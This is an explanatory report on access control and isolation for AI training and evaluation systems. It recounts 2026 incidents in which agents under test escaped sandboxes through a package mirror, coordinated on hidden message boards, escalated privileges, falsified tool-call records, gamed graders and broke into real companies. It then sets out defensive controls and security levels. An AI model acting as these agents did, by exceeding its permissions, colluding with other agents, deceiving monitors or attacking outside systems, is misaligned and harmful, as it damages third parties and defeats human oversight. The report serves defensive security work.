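# Access control and isolation for AI systems under development: preventing unauthorised commands and connections

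## What is being protected, and from whom

Access control determines which people and programs may do what on an organisation's machines. Isolation confines running code so that it cannot affect anything outside its assigned space. Both are branches of computer security much older than machine learning. Companies that train AI models apply them to the systems on which they build and test those models. A wrong instruction there can alter a model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it behaves), send a copy of them elsewhere, or give an unfinished model access to other people's computers. The last of these happened in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

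### The parts of the system

The code repository holds the programs that prepare data, run the training and test the result. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV that draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights. A repository without weights is still worth stealing because it holds part of the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a company cannot protect this know-how by locking away a single file, since it is spread across source code, documents, conversations,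 experimental systems and people's memories.

Datasets, checkpoints, software packages and container images are artefacts, which are stored files that later steps rely on. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, often with the state needed to resume training, and is kept in a checkpoint store. A container image is a ready-made file system from which a job starts. Someone who swaps one of these files can change a model without editing its code, so laboratories want provenance, a verifiable record of which process made an artefact and from what inputs.

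Training runs on a cluster, a large group of machines with graphics processors (GPUs). A job scheduler assigns these machines to workloads, which are jobs such as training runs or evaluations, and can also take the machines back. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek routinely interrupts training jobs to make better use of its GPUs. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the systems that create, configure and stop other systems rather than do the computing themselves. A permission in the control plane gives its holder far more power than a permission on one machine.

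Much of the traffic comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

For tasks such as programming, the model works as an agent, with tools to run code or act on other systems. The code runs in a sandbox, an environment that confines it. Sandboxes range from containers, which share their host's operating-system kernel, to microVMs, small virtual machines that have their own kernel and confine one workload each. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces one attempt at a task through the sandbox service that Amazon built for this kind of training. A worker program receives a task, such as a bug report and the code it refers to, and acquires a sandbox. The model proposes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the output goes back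 to the model, for many turns. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes to the code and applies them in a second sandbox, where tests produce the reward. Both sandboxes are then discarded, and the reward is sent to the learner, the program that updates the weights.

The model sits outside the sandbox on an internal inference service, a set of servers that run the current weights and return the model's output. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, every model call passes through a proxy that records it and forwards it to one of these servers. Finished attempts collect in a data buffer, and the trainer continually draws on the buffer and pushes new weights back to the servers. In *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework, each attempt has a small program that picks the requested tool call out of the model's output and executes it in the sandbox. This program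 is a command channel, which is any route by which an instruction reaches a system. Remote shells and internal programming interfaces are also command channels. Evaluations follow much the same path, except that the scores measure the model and do not change its weights.

Sandboxes need software from outside, which laboratories often supply through a package mirror, an internal server that passes on public software packages so that the sandboxes need no internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's mirror had internet access for the limited purpose of fetching packages. A mirror is a shared service, meaning an internal service that many workloads can reach.

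Finally, there are the staff's coding agents, which edit the repository and operate internal tools, so they can change the system that trains their successors. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions two controls that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has placed on these agents: sandboxes or automatic classifiers for the most autonomous uses, and an automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

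### Commands, connections and the controls on them

In security engineering, a principal is a person, program or AI agent with its own identity, to which an organisation can grant or refuse permission. An unauthorised command is an instruction that a system carries out even though the principal behind it had no permission to give it. Yan and colleagues found an example in their own service. Early deployments did not check the identity of callers to the sandboxes' command interface, and in a live test an unrelated workload on the same cluster ran commands inside sandboxes that did not belong to it. In a grading sandbox, such a command could have changed the files and the reward, and therefore the model trained on that reward.

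An unauthorised connection is a network link that the organisation's rules forbid, whether it runs directly to the destination or through a permitted service. Amazon's team also had six sandboxes that reached the internet despite a label denying them egress, meaning network traffic that leaves an environment. Only a patched version of the software installed the block that the label indicated. The software now rejects the label unless it also installs the blocking rules.

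A principal must pass two checks before the system carries out its command. The first is authentication, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. A principal usually does this by presenting a credential, a secret such as a key or token. The second is authorisation, which NIST defines as both a right to access a system resource and the act of granting that right. DeepSeek's platform runs both checks on every management request, such as one to create or delete a sandbox. A principal on the platform can grant permissions to others, including AI agents, but only permissions it holds itself.

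The distinction matters when many principals share one credential. If a thousand agent runs present the same token, all of them authenticate, but the service cannot distinguish between them. It therefore cannot give one run fewer permissions than another, and nobody can establish afterwards which run did what.

Access control covers both checks, but it works only on requests, so it does nothing about code that never makes one, such as a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel beneath it. Isolation deals with that case by removing the route such code would take. DeepSeek keeps its trusted GPU servers and its untrusted sandboxes on separate networks, with a single permitted path between them. Monitoring records and examines what happens. Its basic tool is the audit log, a record of who did what, when and with what permission, protected against alteration. The problems caused by not having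 one tend to appear late. Amazon's team closed its open command interface by requiring a separate token for each sandbox, but Yan and colleagues say they cannot vouch for its past use because the service kept no request logs.

In practice these categories overlap. Anthropic built a classifier that recognises an attempt to escape a test environment and blocks the tool call before it runs, so monitoring also serves as access control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) groups the safeguards slightly differently. It separates monitoring from security measures, divides security measures into workload isolation and network isolation, and adds alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended, as a third safeguard. For Astra, a model then in development, OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger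 protection of the weights and additional monitoring. Using several controls, so that protection does not depend on any single one, is called defence in depth.

### Four sources of unauthorised action

An outsider with a stolen credential starts with the access its owner had. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers used a model from one of OpenAI's rivals to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, which gave them access to some internal systems, including the main code repository. The researchers shared their findings with OpenAI. The damage from a stolen credential depends heavily on standing access, which is permission that a principal holds all the time rather than only for a particular task. Anthropic reports that it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights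 or customer data.

A malicious insider holds the same permissions lawfully and knows where things are. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives' travel. The charge is unproven, but an assistant that can search everything on an employee's behalf widens what one employee can find. Both cases concern information rather than commands to a training system, but a researcher who may submit jobs and overwrite checkpoints needs no further permission to sabotage a model.

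Some threats come from employees' mistakes rather than from theft or malice. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning), which the company tries hard to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified the sandbox tools for their own work and that nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. The company says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Employees can often change the settings of the isolation boundary itself, and one wrong setting opens the boundary for every run that depends on it.

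The model starts inside the development environment and acts through its tools. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an agent in the company's research environment could have a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, and many workloads held the same credential for the package mirror. In Amazon's service, model-generated code runs with full administrator rights within its container, on a kernel that it shares with other workloads, and Yan and colleagues explicitly claim no protection against a malicious neighbouring workload. Huang and colleagues report that agents at DeepSeek, while looking for the answers to their tasks, scanned for reachable services and tried to forge user requests to the service that executes commands in the sandbox.

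Some of the damage at DeepSeek had no such motive. One agent ran an ordinary text search across the whole file system and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. The usual remedy for all four sources is least privilege, which gives a principal only the permissions its current task needs. This is hardest to apply to an agent, because the people who set the permissions do not know in advance which commands the task will require.

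More than one of these sources can contribute to the same incident. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside partner's test environment, and the models used it.

### Why a model in development needs its own treatment

The two companies' monitoring seems to have partly reflected an expectation that an unreleased model is safer than a released one, since it has no public users and a few trained people look after it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding use and the largest training runs, and Anthropic writes that its security drive of spring 2026 missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

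The first problem with this expectation is that a model in development often runs without its safeguards. They may not exist yet, or the testers may have switched them off to measure the model's full capabilities. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during a hacking evaluation could fall below one per cent of its baseline when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, the company's coding product. These are OpenAI's own figures, obtained after the incident, and they cover only one kind of test. But they suggest that a released product's behaviour is a poor guide to how the same model will act in the laboratory.

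The number of runs also matters, because a harmful action that is rare in any one run can become likely across many. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, with up to 11,858 at once. A single unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million a day and has held about 380,000 at once. If each sandbox run has a probability *p* of doing something harmful, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. One of Amazon's training runs used about 26,000 sandboxes on average, so with *p* at one in ten thousand, the chance is 93 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, because every sandbox with the same configuration has the same weakness, and agents that can leave messages in a shared service can tell one another about it.

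Training also reinforces whatever scores well, including reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to give a post on a practice website a certain timestamp, through an interface that had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had far more privileges than the task required, and used them to change the time. It was rewarded, which made such exploration more likely in future. Anthropic makes a similar point about cyber evaluations, which select for persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and which testers repeat many thousands of times.

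Anthropic also tested the link directly by training a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking, then placing it in simulated security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure, more so than the same model before that training or several of the company's public models. Another language model simulated the result of every tool call, so the experiment is evidence of the model's willingness to attack but provides little evidence about whether the attacks would have worked. Willingness alone is a problem for the design of controls, because a model trained this way may keep trying other routes after being blocked, where an ordinary program would stop.

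### An example laboratory

We can illustrate the controls with a small invented laboratory that has 40 researchers, one training cluster, one package mirror and one checkpoint store. It runs 1,000 agents at a time, about a twelfth of Amazon's peak. If each run lasts an hour, the laboratory completes 24,000 runs a day, or 600 per researcher, which is too many for people to read all the transcripts.

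Its initial setup is convenient and loose. All 40 researchers have standing access to the code repository, the job scheduler and the checkpoint store. All agent runs use the same credential to access the package mirror. The sandboxes have no route to the internet, but the mirror does because it must fetch new packages.

An outsider with one researcher's credential, a researcher with a grudge and a researcher who mistypes a path therefore start with the same permissions. Each can start a job on the cluster or overwrite any checkpoint in the store. An agent run can do neither, because it can reach only its own sandbox and the mirror. A program outside the sandbox relays its tool calls from the inference service. But all 1,000 runs share the same mirror, which is the only machine they can reach that is connected to the internet.

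## How isolation failed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In spring 2026, OpenAI's research environment was laid out much like the example laboratory, with a separate container for each run and a shared package mirror that was often the only link to the internet. OpenAI hosted the mirror itself, using Artifactory, a package server from the software company JFrog. In its technical report on its models' break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI traces the trouble back to April, almost three months before the break-in.

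OpenAI meant some runs to have no internet access or tools, while others could load web pages through a cache where the company enforced central controls. OpenAI's chronology calls the shared credential for the mirror a "reader credential", which suggests that it allowed fetching packages and little else.

### Training runs, April to June

The earliest known sign came on April 20, when an agent wrote a file of its own to the mirror. On May 8, a training run gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. After a long search for a workaround, the agent tried to make the mirror fetch outside material for it. In this type of attack, known as server-side request forgery, an attacker who cannot reach a destination gets a server that can reach it to send the request. The attempt failed,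 but it left another file on the mirror.

Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. By May 13, agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The credential that let them install packages also let them leave text where other runs could read it, so they could do this without bypassing any controls.

By May 26, agents had made the request forgery work and reached the internet, partly with the help of information from the board. The mirror had become an indirect path, a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload, which had permission to use the web cache, found six Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed in public. The agents used these credentials to create a repository on the platform and set up a small relay program there. OpenAI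 has no evidence that this led to the later attack, but agents were already writing to an outside company's platform, through a connection OpenAI had approved, six weeks before the break-in.

Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, as well as instances of unauthorised internet access. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the team took no decisive action.

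The research model that later carried out most of the attack went through reinforcement learning while the board and the indirect path were both open, which may have mattered more than any single connection. When OpenAI reviewed one of the contributing training runs, it found that agents had probed their infrastructure increasingly often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The company believes that training reinforced both behaviours. If so, the open path in May helped to produce a model that looked for such paths.

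### Administrator access, an outage and a restart

The next stage took place during ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, and the agent must build a working attack that retrieves a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run turned the shared credential into an administrator's by exploiting a flaw in how the mirror renewed credentials. This is privilege escalation, in which a principal obtains permissions that nobody granted it. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning the software's maker did not yet know about it. Agents then created their own administrator accounts, and by June 29 they were running their own code on the mirror.

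On June 27, OpenAI's security monitoring detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to find out which services answer, and raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

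It continued until agent traffic overloaded the mirror and took it down late on July 4. An investigation that began the next day found the unauthorised accounts and the agents' code. OpenAI took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Before starting a rebuilt copy, it removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuild also wiped the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

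OpenAI said the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But the June 27 responders had identified it, and another team had seen it in use in May. The decision to resume therefore seems to have been based on a diagnosis of a compromised server that needed repair, although staff could have provided a broader one.

The repair closed the known route to administrator access, but the mirror was still connected to both the agents and the internet, and other flaws remained. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. On July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),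 by METR, an evaluation organisation that OpenAI brought in, examines transcripts from about 21:00 UTC on July 7 onwards. OpenAI's chronology records a successful connection to a public website about three hours later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, agents also found a new way to leave messages on the mirror. METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages, not including files, in the three hours after the first post. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant all of them to work separately, but they took on different jobs, and one agent with an unusually large budget assigned work to hundreds of others.

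On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, as designed, but the agent connected through the mirror instead.

The same day, agents broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as an outside base. Modal says its own platform was not breached. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access to the platform, and posted them on the board.

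The break-in began on July 11. Agents combined the exposed credentials with unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, and were soon running commands on its production servers. In less than 13 hours they went from one worker process to administrator-level access across several clusters. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the worker processes that serve datasets, taken production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

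METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Some declined, and a few argued on the board against particular tactics. Activity dropped early on July 12, when many runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

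When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, OpenAI did not yet know that its models were involved. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the mirror. By then, agents were inside OpenAI's infrastructure, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in a third party's account. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI began its clean-up that day.

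### What the agents were trying to do

Impossible tasks were central to the July attack, as they had been to the first attempts in May. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be possible, but METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. The agents' budgets also contributed, as OpenAI found that the longer a model could reason about its task, the more likely it was to join the board.

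Within hours of starting the main board, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But some of them had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. As a result, hundreds of agents spent days on deceptive schemes to pass this check, which OpenAI's version did not include. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these schemes.

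In explaining the attack, OpenAI stresses the agents' search for solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked and that stealing answers was secondary. If METR is right, keeping every answer off the internet might not have prevented the attack.

METR's numbers are better supported than its account of motives. The numbers come largely from a copy of the message board, while the account of motives relies on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. Three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions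 except where the text notes otherwise.

The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents tampered with the records. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its set, in which an agent had falsified some tool calls, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. All of these cases were small tests, and the transcripts still showed the steps that set them up.

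### Where each control gave way

OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The last column of the table lists the candidates in its chronology.

| Control in place | Why it did not hold | Sign that could have been read earlier |
|---|---|---|
| No direct internet access from the sandboxes | The mirror had internet access, and request-forgery flaws let agents direct its traffic | The failed attempt on May 8; the disallowed access that a team saw in late May |
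| A separate container for each run | Every run with access to the mirror could leave text there for the others | A file written by an agent on April 20; notes to other agents from May 12 |
| A shared credential with limited permissions | A privilege-escalation flaw turned it into an administrator's credential | New administrator accounts on June 26 |
| Security monitoring, with staff on call | The staff identified the activity but let the run continue | The June 27 alert |
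| Repair of the mirror before the restart | The repair closed the known flaw, but others remained and the mirror kept its internet connection | Attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6; internet access on July 8 |
| A virtual machine around the sandbox | Agents gained full control of the machine | The refused outbound connection on July 9 |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on these evaluations | Agents' written plans to use the board and leave the sandbox |

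OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI refined its monitoring techniques with hindsight during the investigation, so this incident is an easier test of them than a new one would be. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one on June 27.

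Several rows in the table involve the mirror. It gave agents a place to communicate, a credential to escalate and a route out, so three seemingly separate controls could all fail through one service. The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, calling the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI had introduced the mirror partly as a safety measure. Agents needed to install packages, and OpenAI reasoned that an internal server would spare them direct contact with public registries and make installation more reliable.

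Keirstead's criticism is stronger for ExploitGym than for OpenAI's research as a whole. ExploitGym has 898 fixed tasks, so its operators can prepare most of the necessary software in advance, whereas a large training run covers tasks whose requirements nobody has listed. Even in such a run, the agents' need for packages does not mean that the server holding them needed a live internet connection while the agents were running. OpenAI's report explains the need for packages much better than the need for a live connection.

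### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six runs, a model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. These six runs formed three incidents, the earliest in April, and all involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for AI developers.

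Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. The prompt to Claude described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company knew about the access. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

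In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target and found a real company whose domain name matched the fictional one. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the target was real.

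Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that did not require a login. The intrusions did not require unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic began the review on July 23, halted all its cyber evaluations the same day and notified the organisations on July 27. The two it could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions.

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set with internet access that its original search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its evaluations and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access, and the search found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. METR has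 agreed to investigate the four incidents, but for now the account of them comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic emphasises that OpenAI's models broke through a barrier with a new exploit, while Claude used a path that was already open. Where an agent can break a barrier, developers need others behind it that do not share its weakness. To catch a path left open, they need to check the environment before the run starts, and a test connection from inside might have been enough to reveal the one Claude used. Amazon's mislabelled sandboxes were also a failure of this second kind.

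An open path is also harder to notice while a run is in progress. OpenAI's agents produced failed requests, a port sweep and eventually an outage. Claude's connections broke no rule the network enforced, so there were no refusals to record. One such environment already had an open connection in January, but neither company realised it until late July. Each run in the four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program reading the transcripts as they appeared would have had time to intervene.

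The contrast is less clear than Anthropic makes it sound. OpenAI's agents needed an exploit to reach the internet through the mirror, but the message board in May relied on permissions they already had. The agents that wrote to Hugging Face on May 26 used a web cache that OpenAI had opened to them. A laboratory can have a barrier that blocks direct attempts to get through and still grant a permission that nobody thought of as an opening.

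The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, also reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving agents from companies other than OpenAI.

### Operational failure or misalignment

On July 30, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models were told to attack systems, and were told in the prompt that they could not reach anything real. On this view, they followed their instructions under a false belief, for which the people who configured the environment were responsible.

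Anthropic has since withdrawn part of that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies of the model that saw individual tool results without the preceding context were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It names recklessness as a second problem.

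The original explanation fits the other models no better. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The research model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, since it carried on in most reruns.

A false belief explains even less of what happened at OpenAI, which calls its models' behaviour misaligned. METR found that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined the attack because they expected it to help the group. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting other agents' goals.

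There is still a strong case against OpenAI's operational decisions. Its staff saw disallowed internet access in May, diagnosed the activity on the mirror in June and restarted the evaluations in July. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident.

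Both explanations seem correct, and both are needed. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the evidence supports this, since Claude needed no exploit to get out. At OpenAI, isolation existed and persistent models found a way past it, so the models' behaviour explains more of what happened. But stopping the run on June 27 and keeping it stopped would probably have prevented the attack, whatever the models were inclined to do.

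Because models can be misaligned, people who build controls have reason to assume that an agent will use any opening it finds and that its explanations may mislead whoever reads them. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the incident transcripts, those that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

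## Deciding how much protection a project needs

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came largely from work outside the two companies' security priorities. A laboratory can look for such gaps in advance by reviewing its systems in a fixed order. It first lists its assets, principals and command channels, and records which principal may do what to which asset. It then sorts its workloads into tiers by risk and chooses the strongest adversary it intends to resist. It chooses controls last, because each control has to stop a particular adversary from misusing a particular permission.

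### Assets, principals and channels

The example laboratory's assets include its code repository, datasets, checkpoint store, job scheduler and package mirror, the graders that score its agents, and the credentials for all of these. The list also needs to include the outside computers that the laboratory's machines can reach, even though the laboratory does not own them. Hugging Face would not have appeared on a list of OpenAI's assets, but it suffered much of the damage in July.

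The principals are the 40 researchers, three of whom also operate the cluster, and three kinds of program: training jobs, agent runs and the staff's coding agents. Programs are easy to leave out of a list that starts from staff accounts. *Cyber AI Profiles* (Farmer and Abutouq) reports that a NIST draft urges organisations to keep inventories of models, agents, interfaces, keys and datasets, and of the permissions held by AI tools embedded in other software.

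Command channels take the most thought. The scheduler, the remote shells and the program that relays agents' tool calls are obvious ones. The package mirror can be one too, because it accepts requests, and at OpenAI one kind of request left text that other agents read and acted on. The laboratory therefore has to list every operation that a credential allows on each shared service, including those nobody means to use.

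A small table can then list the permissions each principal needs for its work, which are far fewer than the laboratory's initial setup allows.

| Principal | Code repository | Job scheduler | Checkpoint store | Package mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Read; propose changes | Start and stop own jobs | Read own project's checkpoints when a task requires it | No access |
| Operator | Read; propose changes | Stop any job | Delete old checkpoints | Change settings |
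| Training job | Read one approved version | No access | Read its starting checkpoint; add new ones | Fetch packages |
| Agent run | No access | No access | No access | Fetch packages |
| Coding agent | Read; propose changes | No access | No access | No access |

The main change is that nobody can overwrite files in the checkpoint store any more. A researcher can no longer destroy a colleague's model by mistyping a path. One with a grudge can still start a job that produces a bad checkpoint, but the good checkpoint remains in the store.

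The table records only what the laboratory intends. OpenAI's "reader credential" would have appeared in it as "fetch packages", just as the agent runs do here. The entries also go out of date. The *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary government code from January 2025, asks developers to review threats regularly and to address the risks that new settings create. Many of the 2026 problems began with a setting, so a configuration change is a better prompt for a review than a calendar date.

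### Two tiers of workload

The strictest controls are too slow and expensive to apply to everything, so laboratories sort their work by how much protection it needs. OpenAI now requires its strictest safeguards for any workload that involves Astra and for all other cyber-related workloads.

The example laboratory adopts a similar rule with two tiers. The upper tier covers hacking evaluations, any run without the usual safeguards, and any use of a new model with tools until the laboratory has tested that model. The lower tier covers routine coding tasks with a tested model, data preparation and small experiments. Doubtful cases go in the upper tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same precaution for capabilities, saying that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had passed it, even without direct evidence.

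Sorting by task has a serious weakness, however. The agents that first tried to misuse OpenAI's mirror were working on a spreadsheet and a protein database, and this rule could have put both projects in the lower tier. The lower tier therefore needs minimum protections, in this case separate credentials for each run and no way to leave text on a shared service.

A shared service belongs to the highest tier of any workload that uses it. The laboratory's single mirror serves both tiers, so it counts as upper-tier even when nearly all its traffic is routine. The laboratory must either protect it to that standard or run a separate mirror for each tier.

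### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024), provides the most widely used scale for deciding which attackers to defend against. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. Each class has a security level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to withstand it. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

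| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
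| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

The researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and interviewed more than 30 experts to decide which measures belonged at each level. They scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, then put each measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight of the attacks were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals may not have considered them.

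SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds insiders and criminal groups together because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The two also overlap in practice, since an outsider who takes over an employee's account or laptop has that employee's permissions. At SL3, fewer people have access to the weights, and they use an interface that makes copying difficult.

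The experts disagreed sharply about how far to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few tens of people have access, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but less about the higher levels. Their opinions on defence against the strongest states ranged from SL3 being sufficient to no system being a significant obstacle. The upper levels are therefore much less certain than the numbering implies.

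RAND presents the levels as a guide for security teams rather than a compliance standard, and does not say which level a given model needs. It advises organisations to get one level working well before investing in the next. To protect its weights from theft, the example laboratory chooses SL2 plus the SL3 measures against insiders, because all 40 of its researchers start with access to every checkpoint.

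### Work since 2024

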